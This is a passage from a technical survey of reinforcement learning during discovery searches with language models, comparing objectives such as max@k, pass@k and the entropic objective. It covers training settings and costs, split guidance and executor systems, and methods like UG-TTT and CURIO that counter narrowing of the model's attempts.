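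Max@k and exponential weighting respond differently to an exceptional result. If the best attempt scored 10 instead of 3, its share of the weight under max@2 would rise from 60% to 87%, and with a score of 100 it would be 99%. Exponential weighting with a fixed β of 1.45 would give it almost all the weight even at 10. The adaptive rule lowers β, and never gives one attempt in a group of four more than about 81%. Doubling all the rewards also doubles the max@k weights, but doesn't change the weights under the adaptive rule.

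The value of k can't exceed the size of the group, so it can't match the total number of attempts in a run with more than one group. With k = 64 in a group of 64, only the best attempt gets any weight, and if two attempts tie for best, neither does. A smaller k makes the update depend less on one result, but it is even further from the run's total.

### When rewards are only 0 or 1

With pass-or-fail rewards, these objectives lose most of their distinctive effect on a single problem. If p is the probability of success, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its derivative with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). The gradient of pass@k is therefore the ordinary gradient of p multiplied by this derivative. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mahdavi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this form. All attempts in a group get the same multiplier, so it changes the size of the group's contribution to the gradient but not its direction.

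The factor does affect the balance between groups. With k = 4, it is 3.4 when 5% of attempts from a parent succeed and 0.5 when half do. This shift towards hard questions helps when training on many questions. In a search, the factor could shift training towards difficult parents, but an objective can't rank one successful attempt above another when the evaluator gives both a 1.

### Results on mathematics questions

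Jiang and colleagues compared several of these objectives with their own, the entropic objective with a constant β of 2. They trained on 103,000 mathematics questions and tested on six collections of competition problems. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 32 attempts. The pass@k and max@k methods used k = 4.

| Objective | 1.5B: one attempt | 1.5B: best of 32 | 7B: one attempt | 7B: best of 32 |
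|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.4 | 37.5 | 26.6 | 45.3 |
| Walder and Karkhanis | 16.7 | 36.6 | – | – |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 20.4 | 42.3 | 26.2 | 51.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | 20.9 | 41.2 | 26.3 | 49.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 21.3 | 42.0 | 28.6 | 48.3 |

The fourth row is *Pass@k Training* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025), another method for pass-or-fail rewards. Jiang and colleagues attribute the second method's poor result to its lack of negative advantages, which made the model's output lose variety quickly. Only the best-of-32 columns matter for discovery, and a pass@k method came first in them for both models. Jiang and colleagues attribute their own method's better single-attempt results to its weights, which don't vanish on questions the model usually gets right. Those results matter little in a search on one pass-or-fail problem, because a model that usually succeeds has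 already solved the problem.

Tests that allow more attempts per problem are closer to a real search. Jiang and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 solutions per problem and found that, for three of five models, training with GRPO solved fewer problems than the untrained model when more than 256 attempts were allowed. The entropic objective beat the untrained model in those three cases but not with the other two models. They suggest that, for those two, the best policy was too far from where training began. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the entropic objective at least occasionally solved 8% of the questions that GRPO never solved, while GRPO at least occasionally solved 3% of those that the entropic objective never solved.

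### Comparing objectives on one kernel

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made a more direct comparison on a GPU kernel problem. They kept the model, the parent-selection rule and the number of attempts the same and changed only the training. The best kernel took 1,203 microseconds with the adaptive entropic objective, 1,484 with a constant β of 2, 1,986 with the average reward, and 2,061 without training. Training on the average reward therefore helped little, and only the adaptive objective produced a kernel faster than the best human one, which took 1,371 microseconds.

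Each result comes from one run on one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could improve the alternatives. The constant-β result depends on the units of the reward. The experiment is good evidence for adapting β when there is no time to tune it, but it doesn't show how a well-chosen constant would perform. It also didn't include max@k or a top-fraction objective, both of which work with continuous scores and could replace the advantage formula in the same search.

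| Method | What it needs | Second-best of 0, 1, 2, 3 | Effect of reward scale | Tests on a single search problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | A positive weight for each reward | Imitated, with less weight than the best | Depends on the weight function | A threshold version, ReST-EM, on bin packing |
| Relative entropy policy search | A KL budget | Imitated, with 18% of the weight at ln 2 | None | Its budget idea, in TTT-Discover |
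| Risk-seeking policy gradient | The fraction to keep | More likely at ½, zero weight at ¼ | Proportional | Symbolic regression |
| GRPO in ThetaEvolve | A group of attempts, clipping limits | More likely | Cancels if divided by the standard deviation | Open mathematical problems |
| EvoTune | Pairs, and the original model for comparison | Preferred as strongly as the best | None, since only order matters | Packing and routing heuristics |
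| MiGrATe | An archive and a mixture suited to the task | Depends on the past attempts in the group | Proportional | Words, molecules and grid puzzles |
| Max@k | A value of k, no larger than the group | More likely at k = 2, less likely at k = 3 | Proportional | None; compared on sets of mathematics questions |
| Pass@k | Rewards of 0 or 1 | Not applicable | Fixed by the 0-or-1 reward | None; compared on sets of mathematics questions |
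| Entropic, constant β | A β suited to the reward's units | Depends on β | Strong | One kernel run |
| Entropic, adaptive β | A KL target | Less likely | None | All of TTT-Discover's problems |

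## Which model to train, with what settings and at what cost

Besides an objective, a run needs a model with trainable weights, training settings and a budget. TTT-Discover uses nearly the same settings for every problem, from step functions to GPU kernels. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fixed the learning rate, batch size and LoRA rank after early trials and didn't compare alternatives, so their results show that these values work but not whether others would work better.

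### The settings of a standard run

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | gpt-oss-120b, with high reasoning effort |
| Trained weights | LoRA adapter of rank 32 |
| Turns | 50, with one update each |
| Attempts per turn | 8 groups of 64 |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 |
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| KL coefficient λ | 0.1, or 0.01 for the AtCoder contests |
| Tokens per attempt | 32,768, with at most 26,000 for the prompt and reasoning in most domains |

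Training changes the weights, so the model had to be open. The runs used Tinker, a paid service from Thinking Machines that supplies the hardware while the customer writes the training loop. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, explains that Tinker trains only LoRA adapters so that many customers can share one copy of the original model, and that the default rank is 32. TTT-Discover used this default rank.

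Tinker also set the limit of 32,768 tokens, although the model can normally handle 128,000. At high reasoning effort, the model can reach Tinker's limit before it writes any code. So when the prompt and reasoning reach 26,000 tokens, the search program inserts an instruction to give the final answer, which leaves at least 6,768 tokens for the code.

ThetaEvolve also makes 512 attempts per turn, but in 32 groups of 16. If each attempt has a 1% chance of improving on its parent, a group of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one improvement, and a group of 16 has a 15% chance. With larger groups, the update is more likely to compare a success with many failures from the same parent, but the search explores fewer parents per turn.

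Adam changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so 50 steps can move an adapter weight by up to about 0.002. The KL penalty is a tenth as strong in the AtCoder runs, so the model can move further from its starting point.

With one update per batch, every attempt comes from the current version of the model. A second update on the same batch would use attempts from the version before the first update. Even with one update, sampling and training don't match exactly, because they run in separate programs that compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. These small differences can add up over a long attempt. If the training program gave every token a probability 0.01% higher than the sampling program did, its probability for a 16,000-token attempt would be about five times as high.

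TTT-Discover corrects for this with importance sampling, which weights each contribution to the gradient by the training probability divided by the sampling probability. *Evolving in Thought Space* applies the correction to each token separately. A token with a probability of 0.33 in the sampling software and 0.30 in the training software gets a weight of 0.91.

### The budget

A run consists of 25,600 attempts. Each attempt samples an average of 16,000 tokens, for a total of about 410 million, and prompts of about 3,000 tokens each add another 77 million. Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate that a run costs around $500, or about two cents per attempt.

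The prices that Huynh lists for July 2026 allow a rough check of the cost. Tinker charged $0.44 per million tokens for sampling from gpt-oss-120b and $0.52 per million for training it. At those prices, sampling would cost about $180 and training, including on the prompt tokens, about $253. The total would be about $433, plus a smaller charge for reading the prompts. On 17 July the sampling price rose to $0.84 and the training price to $0.737, which brings the total to about $700.

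These figures cover only the model. The evaluator needs its own hardware, including H100 graphics processors to time the kernels. On the mathematical problems, 25,600 programs with a ten-minute limit each could run for up to 4,267 hours in total.

Despite its size, gpt-oss-120b is affordable to train because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token. It has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active at a time, according to *GPT OSS 120B*, a page by the hosting company Doubleword. Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* says that the cost of mixture-of-experts models is proportional to their active parameters. Qwen3-8B, a conventional model, uses all 8 billion of its parameters for every token. Before the price rise, gpt-oss-120b therefore cost only 10% more than Qwen3-8B to sample from and 30% more to train.

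TTT-Discover was run with both models, using the same settings and number of attempts:

| Model | Erdős bound (lower is better) | First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.380932 | 1.50525 | 0.9472 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| gpt-oss-120b, independent attempts | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |

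The trained large model performed better than the trained small one on all three problems. The trained small model did better than independent attempts from the large model on two of the problems, but worse on the Erdős problem. On circle packing, the small model matched the best known results for 26 and 32 circles. At these prices the larger model is the obvious choice, but the decision is harder when the most capable model is expensive to train or has closed weights.

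### Training a small model to direct a large one

Guidance-TTT, the system in *Evolving in Thought Space*, divides the work between two models. A small guidance model proposes a change in words, and a larger model with fixed weights, the executor, writes the code. The guidance model is Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, and the usual executor is GLM-5.2, a much stronger model. An attempt has four steps:

1. The search program picks a parent with TTT-Discover's rule.
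2. The guidance model reads the parent's score and two short summaries, one of the program and one of how it differs from its own parent. It then proposes a change.
3. The executor receives the parent's full code and the proposal, and writes a complete new program with new summaries.
4. The evaluator scores the program, and the score becomes the reward for the proposal.

Each turn uses eight parents with 16 proposals per parent, and the executor carries out each proposal once, so a run of 30 turns makes 3,840 attempts. Training updates only the guidance model, using the adaptive entropic objective and TTT-Discover's LoRA rank, learning rate and usual KL coefficient. Because the executor's weights never change, it can be a closed model, such as GPT-5.4, which one run used.

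Two of the test problems were polyomino packing and TriMul. In polyomino packing, the candidate is a C++ program that packs irregular pieces made of squares, and its score reflects how densely it packs them in 70 test cases. TriMul, the kernel that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used to compare objectives, performs a step in the protein-structure program AlphaFold. This table compares different versions of the system, all with Qwen3-8B:

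| Version | Polyomino score | TriMul runtime in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained guidance, GLM-5.2 writes the code | 91.89 | 1,226 |
| Frozen guidance, GLM-5.2 writes the code | 84.85 | 1,257 |
| Qwen3-8B trains to write whole solutions | 41.63 | 9,665 |
| Trained guidance that also sees a second parent's summary | 82.12 | 1,167 |

The score of 91.89 beat the best human program, at 89.10. Training the guidance model added seven points. The version trained on whole solutions scored 41.63, but it didn't use GLM-5.2, and adding GLM-5.2 with an untrained guide accounts for 43 of the 50 points between the two versions. The gap therefore doesn't show that training on ideas is better than training on whole solutions. A fairer test would use the same model to write the code in both versions.

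Even the seven points are uncertain, because each version had only one run. Showing the guidance model a second parent lowered the polyomino score by almost ten points, more than training had raised it. On TriMul, the same change helped more than training did. Larger guidance models didn't reliably help. The polyomino score fell to 89.80 with a 14-billion-parameter model, and a 32-billion-parameter model also did worse than the smallest one. But on TriMul, the 14-billion-parameter model led to a kernel that took 1,129 microseconds, the best result among the automated systems tested.

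On TriMul, the gain from training the guide rather than keeping it frozen is 31 microseconds, or 2.5%, which is also smaller than the variation between timing sessions. In a separate session, the kernels from the runs with the 8- and 14-billion-parameter guides took 1,297 and 1,215 microseconds, 6% and 8% longer than in the main results.

### Is the split system cheaper?

To compare costs, *Evolving in Thought Space* replaces GLM-5.2 with gpt-oss-120b, the model that TTT-Discover trains. On polyomino packing, the split system, Guidance-TTT, scored 83.19 for about $120, and TTT-Discover scored 83.72 for about $283. Guidance-TTT cost about 58% less and scored nearly as high.

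Guidance-TTT cost less in total only because it made 3,840 attempts, while TTT-Discover made 25,600. Each Guidance-TTT attempt cost more, at about 3.1 cents compared with 1.1 cents for TTT-Discover, though the two runs used different hardware and services, which could explain part of the difference. At 1.1 cents each, 3,840 TTT-Discover attempts would have cost about $42. We don't know TTT-Discover's score at that point, so we can't say which method gives the better result for the same money.

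The choice of executor mattered more than training the guide. With the 8-billion-parameter guide, the polyomino score was 91.89 with GLM-5.2 as executor, 85.32 with GPT-5.4 and 83.19 with gpt-oss-120b.

### Separating the idea from the code

Apart from cost, the main argument for splitting the work is credit assignment, or working out which part of an attempt earned its reward. In TTT-Discover, the whole attempt shares one advantage, so a misspelled variable in the code can make the model less likely to propose an excellent kernel idea again. Guidance-TTT trains only on the proposal, so training focuses on what to change and the executor keeps its coding ability.

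But the reward still comes from the finished program, so the guidance model can be penalised for the executor's mistakes. In the polyomino run, 404 of the 3,840 programs (10.5%) were invalid, all because they failed to compile or parse. In the TriMul run, 1,390 (36.2%) were invalid, mostly because they gave wrong results.

In turn 21 of the polyomino run, two proposals from the same parent contained the same idea, which was to adjust the shape of the packing to its local density. For one proposal, the executor used variables before defining them, so the program didn't compile and the proposal received an advantage of about −1.00. For the other, it wrote a working program that scored 91.3173, and the proposal received about +0.90. The update therefore discouraged one proposal and encouraged the other. The working program scored 0.039 lower than its parent, but its advantage was positive because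 the formula compares a program only with others from the same parent, and four of those 16 had failed to compile.

The executor's mistakes add noise, which could be reduced by running each proposal several times, but Guidance-TTT runs it once. The mistakes also systematically favour ideas that are easier to implement, so the guidance model learns to propose what the executor can carry out. This helps find a good program, but it may steer the search away from a better idea that the executor rarely gets right. Unlike a frozen executor, TTT-Discover could learn to write the difficult code.

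The gpt-oss-120b comparison is the best evidence for the split, because the same model wrote the code in both systems and the split system reached a similar score with only 15% as many attempts. But the comparison doesn't include a version with frozen guidance, so the advantage could come entirely from having a second model plan the changes, not from better credit assignment.

### Training a model to redesign the search

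*HarnessTTT* trains a model to write the procedure, or harness, that the executor follows. The harness includes the executor's instructions, reusable advice, Python tools, code that runs between its steps, and settings such as the temperature. For circle packing, the trained model wrote a tool that calculates the largest possible radii for a given set of centres, so the executor could compare layouts without using an evaluator call.

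In the main experiments, one copy of Qwen3.5-9B is the proposer, which writes the harnesses, and another is the frozen executor. In each of 20 rounds, the proposer writes 32 harnesses. The executor uses each one to improve the best program so far, with up to 20 evaluator calls, and the harness's score is the best valid result. A separate program checks the generated tools before they run. The next round starts from the best program found, and the proposer revises the best harness and one runner-up. Training updates a rank-64 LoRA adapter, with three passes over each round's data because there are few harnesses to learn from.

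The reward depends on how much of the distance to a published reference score the harness covers. If b is the best score before the round, u the reference and s the harness's score, the gain is

g = (s − b) / (u − b)

Suppose higher scores are better and the reference is 0.95. Raising the best score from 0.90 to 0.91 gives a gain of 0.2, and so does raising it from 0.940 to 0.942. For a positive gain g, the reward is 3 · tanh(g/3), which is close to g when g is small and never exceeds 3. A harness that does worse than the previous best gets a negative reward, down to −1, and one that fails gets −1.

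Once the search has passed the reference, the formula divides by the best score instead of the remaining distance, so further gains add very little reward. The method treats all valid harnesses in a group as tied if their rewards differ by less than 0.001, but TTT-Discover's Erdős record is only 0.013% better than the best human bound. The training signal can therefore disappear when the search starts to set new records.

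The advantage combines two terms:

Aᵢ = 0.7 · (rᵢ − average of the other rewards) + 0.3 · (softmax(r/T)ᵢ − 1/K)

The softmax gives each harness a share of the weight proportional to the exponential of its reward divided by T, as in the entropic objective with 1/T in place of β. K is the number of harnesses in the group, and T is a quarter of the range of the valid rewards. The second term, called max-sharpening, favours the best harness. If all the rewards shrink by the same factor, the first term shrinks with them but the second stays the same size.

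| Rewards | Advantages, in the same order |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1.47, −0.53, +0.45, +1.55 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | −0.085, −0.064, −0.012, +0.161 |

When rewards are large, the method behaves much like training on the average, and the second-best harness becomes more likely. When rewards are small, only the best harness becomes more likely, and the total advantages shrink, so small and possibly accidental differences have less influence than under TTT-Discover's adaptive β.

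*HarnessTTT* compares this objective with GRPO and with an untrained proposer, using 32 harnesses per round for 15 rounds. On a scale where this objective's final result is 1.00, GRPO reached 0.38 on circle packing and 0.26 on the matrix-determinant problem, and the untrained proposer reached 0.14 and 0.21. Another test varied the number of harnesses per round from 2 to 32, and 32 gave the best results on both problems. But the number of rounds stayed the same, so the search with 32 harnesses also had at least twice the budget of any other. Each setting had only one run.

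Another experiment compared three ways to use the reward: training the proposer, training the executor, or keeping both fixed and revising the harness from text feedback. Each method had 16 model runs per round, and those that wrote harnesses used half of their runs to do so. After 128 runs, training the proposer had reached normalised scores of 1.00 on the Erdős problem and 0.90 on the second autocorrelation inequality, while text feedback had reached 0.34 and 0.41. Training the executor had reached 0.26 on the autocorrelation inequality and was still below the plotted range on the Erdős problem, even though it had twice as many evaluator calls per round.

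This suggests that training the proposer works better on a small budget. However, the comparison used only 320 runs per method, while TTT-Discover normally trains on 25,600 attempts. In the published full-scale results, HarnessTTT was slightly ahead of TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B on the Erdős problem (0.380919 against 0.380932) and behind it on the second autocorrelation inequality (0.9339 against 0.9472). The numbers of runs also aren't directly comparable, because the basic harness allows 36 calls to the executor with up to 8,192 tokens each. A single run could produce almost 295,000 tokens, compared with an average of 16,000 in a TTT-Discover attempt.

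A harness can be moved to another model, whereas a LoRA adapter fits only the model it was trained with. *HarnessTTT* took harnesses developed with the 9-billion-parameter executor and continued the search with GPT-5.5. The TriMul runtime fell from 1,261 to 1,147 microseconds, and the score in one AtCoder contest rose from 714 million to 850 million. The new search did worse on the first autocorrelation inequality, reaching 1.50681 compared with 1.50468 for the smaller executor. GPT-5.5 is a stronger model and had more time to search, so these results don't isolate the harness's contribution. A more controlled test compared the original harness with the trained one on five other executors, with 48 search steps each. The trained harness raised the average score over 11 tasks for all five, by 1.2 to 13.4 points, in a single search per executor.

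## When the attempts become too alike

Training on the best attempts makes the next batch resemble them, so the model gradually stops trying other approaches. Suppose a model writes two kinds of algorithm equally often, one of them scores slightly better, and each update multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.2. After 25 updates, the other kind makes up about 1% of the attempts, or five in a batch of 512. After 50 updates, it makes up one attempt in 9,000 and usually won't appear in a batch. The average reward can keep rising because the model writes fewer weak programs, but the best reward stalls once the favoured kind of algorithm has reached its limit.

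A good idea is especially easy to lose when its first implementation is mediocre. The entropic objective makes most attempts in a group less likely, and TTT-Discover's archive keeps only the best two of the 64 candidates from each parent. The idea can therefore disappear from both the model's output and the archive before the search has refined it.

*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* describes searches with frozen models on a brain-activity task where lower scores are better. An image-recognition network applied to spectrograms scored 0.557, and two modified versions did worse, at 0.702 and 0.565. A search guided only by scores then dropped the network for hand-crafted features, and its next programs scored 4.08 and 9.43. The ARTS model found from the training logs that the error was still falling when training stopped, and it kept refining the network until it reached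 0.467. A model trained during the search may learn to stop proposing an abandoned approach, which a frozen model would still propose as often as before.

### Signs of narrowing

The simplest check is to plot the best and the average reward of each turn. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) shows that the two can move in opposite directions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on 128 mathematics problems, with the most common answer treated as correct. Training raised the accuracy of a single attempt from 35.4% to 48.1%, but when a second model chose the best of 32 attempts, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 52.6%. Training with an exploration bonus gave 36.5% and 56.9%, so the bonus removed most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy and about half of the loss in best-of-32 accuracy. Rewarding the most common answer narrows a model more directly than an evaluator does,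 so the effect in a discovery run may be weaker.

A flat best reward isn't proof of narrowing, because the search may have reached the optimum. It helps to sort the valid programs of each turn into families, such as gradient descent, linear programming and simulated annealing, and to calculate the entropy of the mixture:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of programs in family i. One family gives 0 bits, two equally common families give 1 bit, and four equally common families give 2 bits. If one family has 90% of the programs and another has 10%, H is 0.47 bits, although the number of families is still two.

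A third figure to log is the share of groups whose attempts all get the same reward, because these groups provide no training signal. Groups in which every reward is zero should be counted separately, because their attempts are failing, while equal positive rewards usually mean that the model is repeating one solution. If scores are continuous, the share should also include groups whose rewards are nearly equal.

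### Rewarding disagreement between adapters

Riaz and colleagues designed UG-TTT to keep a run from narrowing. It trains five LoRA adapters on top of one copy of Qwen3-8B. The adapters take turns writing attempts, and afterwards all five calculate their probabilities for every token of every attempt. Their disagreement at a token is

H(average of the five distributions) − average of the five values of H

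where H is now the entropy over possible next tokens. If two adapters both give two tokens a 50% chance, each term is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. If one adapter is certain of the first token and the other is certain of the second, the average distribution is still 50–50, but each adapter's own entropy is zero, so the disagreement is 1 bit. The measure thus ignores choices that all the adapters consider open and picks out those on which they have learned different things.

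Most tokens in a program are routine, so UG-TTT averages the disagreement over only the 7% of tokens where it is highest. It then expresses the result as z, the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average, and adds a bonus to the attempt's advantage:

bonus = γ · (average size of the group's advantages) · z, with γ = 0.1 · min(β/2, 10)

The bonus grows with β, which rises as the rewards in a group become more alike. At β = 20, γ reaches its maximum of 1. An attempt with z = 2 then gets a bonus twice the size of the group's average advantage, so training can make even a failed attempt more likely. On problems where good solutions differ by thousandths, β can easily stay above 20, so γ may stay at 1 for much of the run, even as the rewards become more alike.

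Adapters that train on the same attempts soon become the same, and their disagreement vanishes. To prevent this, UG-TTT stacks the adapters' A matrices vertically and adds a regulariser that rewards a large nuclear norm, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. For example, if two adapters have one row each, of length 1, the sum is √2 (about 1.41) when the rows point in the same direction and 2 when they are perpendicular. The regulariser therefore pushes the adapters to respond to different features of the input. In a circle-packing run without it, disagreement in the last turn was about 3,000 times lower than with it.

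Riaz and colleagues compared UG-TTT with TTT-Discover on four problems. Higher rewards are better, and the entropies are from the last turn.

| Problem | Best reward, TTT-Discover | Best reward, UG-TTT | Entropy, TTT-Discover | Entropy, UG-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | 0.6381 | 0.6406 | 0.70 | 1.71 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8532 | 0.8563 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
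| Circle packing, 26 circles | 2.6302 | 2.6359 | 0.70 | 1.23 |
| Erdős overlap | 2.6174 | 2.6167 | 0.67 | 1.62 |

With UG-TTT, the entropy across program families averaged about 1.42 bits, against 0.65 with TTT-Discover. That is as varied as 2.7 equally common families, compared with 1.6. By the end of the TTT-Discover runs, a single family made up 82% to 93% of the valid programs. Riaz and colleagues attribute this kind of collapse to training on the average reward, but their TTT-Discover runs used the adaptive entropic objective, which favours the best attempts, so favouring them doesn't prevent the collapse.

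The gains in reward are less convincing than those in entropy. Each method had one run per problem, with six turns of 64 attempts. This gives 384 attempts, compared with the usual 25,600. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the two rewards correspond to bounds of 1.567 and 1.561, while a full TTT-Discover run with the same model reached 1.50525. UG-TTT matched the best known result only on circle packing.

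UG-TTT's gain on the second autocorrelation inequality also depended on turning off a feature that can cut an attempt's reasoning short when the adapters agree. With the feature on, the best reward was 0.8415, below TTT-Discover's 0.8532. Riaz and colleagues turned it off for this problem and the Erdős problem after pilot runs showed that it hurt performance, and left it on for the other two problems.

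### Rewarding surprising tokens

CURIO, the system by Feng and colleagues, adds its bonus to individual tokens. For each token it reads or writes, a language model produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. CURIO trains a small network to predict an encoded form of the next hidden state from the current one and the token just written. A large prediction error suggests that the attempt has reached an unfamiliar state.

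The training program standardises the errors over the whole batch, which gives each token a value z, and uses

token's advantage = A + η · z

where A is the ordinary advantage. It adds the bonus only if the token was not the model's most probable choice at that point. The weight η starts at 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the problem, and falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its initial value by about turn 40 of 50. Early in a run with η = 0.5, an unusual token with z = 3 in an attempt with an advantage of −0.9 ends up at +0.6. The update then encourages that one choice while discouraging most of the attempt around it. The bonus can also be negative, so an unusual token that leads somewhere predictable becomes less likely.

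A high error doesn't necessarily indicate a new idea, because the error also depends on how good the predictor is and how much the model has changed since the last turn. The encoder and the predictor train together, so they could reduce the error to zero by encoding every state identically. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the method prevents this. The bonus also doesn't help when every attempt fails, because CURIO skips groups with identical rewards.

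The control is the same program with η set to zero, so it trains as TTT-Discover does, on the task reward only. All runs had the full budget of 25,600 attempts, and the table shows averages over three runs. The last two rows are benchmark scores on two single-cell datasets that the search never used.

| Problem | 8B: control | 8B: CURIO | 14B: control | 14B: CURIO | 235B: control | 235B: CURIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
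| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.380995 | 0.380932 | 0.380979 | 0.380919 | 0.380918 | 0.380880 |
| First autocorrelation (lower) | 1.50546 | 1.50513 | 1.50608 | 1.50591 | 1.50376 | 1.50315 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.9463 | 0.9481 | 0.9391 | 0.9418 | 0.9562 | 0.9588 |
| Third autocorrelation (lower) | 1.4935 | 1.4846 | 1.4592 | 1.4578 | 1.4561 | 1.4549 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.63598 | 2.63598 | 2.63598 | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |
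| Matrix determinant (higher) | 0.5809 | 0.6048 | 0.5864 | 0.6061 | 0.7846 | 0.9284 |
| Denoising, PBMC (higher) | 0.6842 | 0.7009 | 0.6901 | 0.7052 | 0.7011 | 0.7156 |
| Denoising, Tabula (higher) | 0.6468 | 0.7165 | 0.7012 | 0.7218 | 0.7254 | 0.7408 |

Circle packing didn't improve because the control already matched the best known value. Most of the other differences are small, and Feng and colleagues don't report how much the three runs varied. The original TTT-Discover run with Qwen3-8B reached 0.380932 on the Erdős problem without a bonus. This equals CURIO's average, so the gain there may be no larger than the usual difference between runs.

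The consistency of the results is better evidence. Feng and colleagues chose the bonus weights from tests on the 14-billion-parameter model, so the comparison at that size is too favourable to CURIO. But on the five mathematical problems with room for improvement, CURIO also won all ten comparisons at the other two sizes, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the bonus had no effect. The bonus weight does need tuning, because at 0.8, the highest value tested, CURIO did worse than the control on some problems.

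### Does variety cause the gains?

Riaz and colleagues call variety the mechanism behind their results. As evidence, they choose a technique from UG-TTT's best program on each problem and count how many of each method's 30 best attempts use it. On the first autocorrelation inequality, 18 of UG-TTT's attempts used the technique and 1 of TTT-Discover's did. But the best attempts in a run often descend from the same few parents, so a technique chosen from one run would probably be rarer in another even if the two methods were equally good. On the Erdős problem, the chosen technique, starting from a sine wave, appeared in six of UG-TTT's best attempts and none of TTT-Discover's. TTT-Discover still had the higher reward on that problem, even though UG-TTT's entropy advantage there was the second largest of the four problems.

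The families are also only a rough guide to the ideas behind the programs. Riaz and colleagues assign them by searching the code for patterns, which for the autocorrelation problems describe the outer search loop. On the second autocorrelation inequality, TTT-Discover's best program was an evolutionary algorithm written in about 130 lines of Python, while UG-TTT's best program called differential evolution, an evolutionary algorithm from a standard library. The two programs count as different families, although both improve a population of step functions by mutation and recombination.

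One experiment did remove the supposed cause, the regulariser, and the best circle-packing reward fell from 2.6359 to 2.6302. However, 2.6302 is also the reward listed for TTT-Discover, and the paper says in some places that its TTT-Discover comparison had one adapter and in another that it had five. The two results may come from the same run, in which case the experiment adds no independent evidence.

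Feng and colleagues are more cautious. They report that CURIO's programs were more varied than the control's, but they don't claim that this caused the better results. Their measure of the difference between two programs is

0.1 · (difference in characters) + 10 · (difference in lines) + 0.5 · (number of character types found in only one program)

In the last part of the Erdős runs, the average difference was 411 for CURIO and 331 for the control. About six extra lines of 30 characters would produce that gap of 80, even if they were comments. Two programs with different algorithms but the same length, number of lines and set of characters would have a difference of zero. The control didn't narrow steadily by this measure either. Its values on the Erdős problem over four successive stages were 290, 323, 206 and 331.

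More variety isn't always better. *BayesEvolve* (2026) compared search methods on numerical test functions and tracked how different the latest 20 candidates were from one another. Random proposals from a language model stayed varied to the end but didn't find the best solutions. The most successful method narrowed its search late in the run, after it had gathered evidence about where to look. Neither study of the bonuses tried shuffling them among the attempts or tokens, which would be a stronger test because it would keep their size but remove their connection to disagreement or surprise.

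### Cheaper remedies

TTT-Discover already has three settings that limit narrowing: the KL penalty, the exploration term used to choose parents, and the sampling temperature. Riaz and colleagues used all three in the runs that ended with one dominant family, although their KL coefficient was only 0.01, a tenth of TTT-Discover's usual value.

In theory, a KL penalty keeps every approach alive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the policy with the best balance of average reward and KL penalty is

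π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/λ)

so anything the original model could write keeps a probability above zero. That probability can still be tiny. With λ = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, two approaches that started out equally likely end up at odds of 22,000 to 1, so the weaker one would appear about once in a whole run of 25,600 attempts. The penalty can be weak beside the entropic advantages, too. Riaz and colleagues apply it token by token, and with their coefficient, a token whose probability has risen tenfold loses 0.023, while the best attempt in one of their groups of eight can have an advantage of nearly 11.

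*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the training objective itself creates the pressure to narrow, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and so needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which leads the model to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In a discovery run, that would preserve variety, but the model would concentrate less on the outcomes with the highest rewards. On the Erdős problem, a nearly flat function with a reward of 2.0 would remain about three-quarters as likely as one with a reward of 2.6.

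Exploration in the archive changes the prompts. If the search picks a parent from a neglected family, the prompt again includes that family's code, and the model may improve it even if it would no longer write such code without an example. Yuksekgonul and colleagues published a comparison of parent-selection rules only for GPU kernels, but they mention that in early experiments a lack of exploration did more harm on other problems. This exploration can only revive a family still in the archive, however, and a model that has narrowed may make the same kind of change to every parent.

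Raising the temperature is the easiest change, but it affects every token, including those where the only alternatives are errors. It also has less effect as the model becomes more certain. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens and gives one of them a 1% chance. A temperature of 1.5 raises that chance to 4.5%. If training then doubles the gap in log-probability between the two tokens, the same temperature gives the less likely one only a 0.2% chance.

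Changing the prompt is another option that takes little extra compute. The ARTS system prompts its model for several ideas with a probability for each, and a separate program draws one at random, because the model tends to pick the first idea when choosing from its own list. In a search with frozen models, removing this step lowered the normalised score on the brain-activity task from 0.809 to 0.506. When the model was trained during the search with this step in place, its ideas covered six to ten categories per task, and their entropy rose during the run on three of the four tasks measured. Training during a search therefore doesn't always narrow the ideas, though ARTS's reward, which doesn't single out the best result, may also have helped keep them varied.

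These remedies require far fewer computing resources than five adapters or an additional prediction network. Neither Riaz and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues tested a stronger KL penalty or a higher temperature, so it is unclear whether either change would have worked as well as their bonuses.

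## When the model exploits the evaluator

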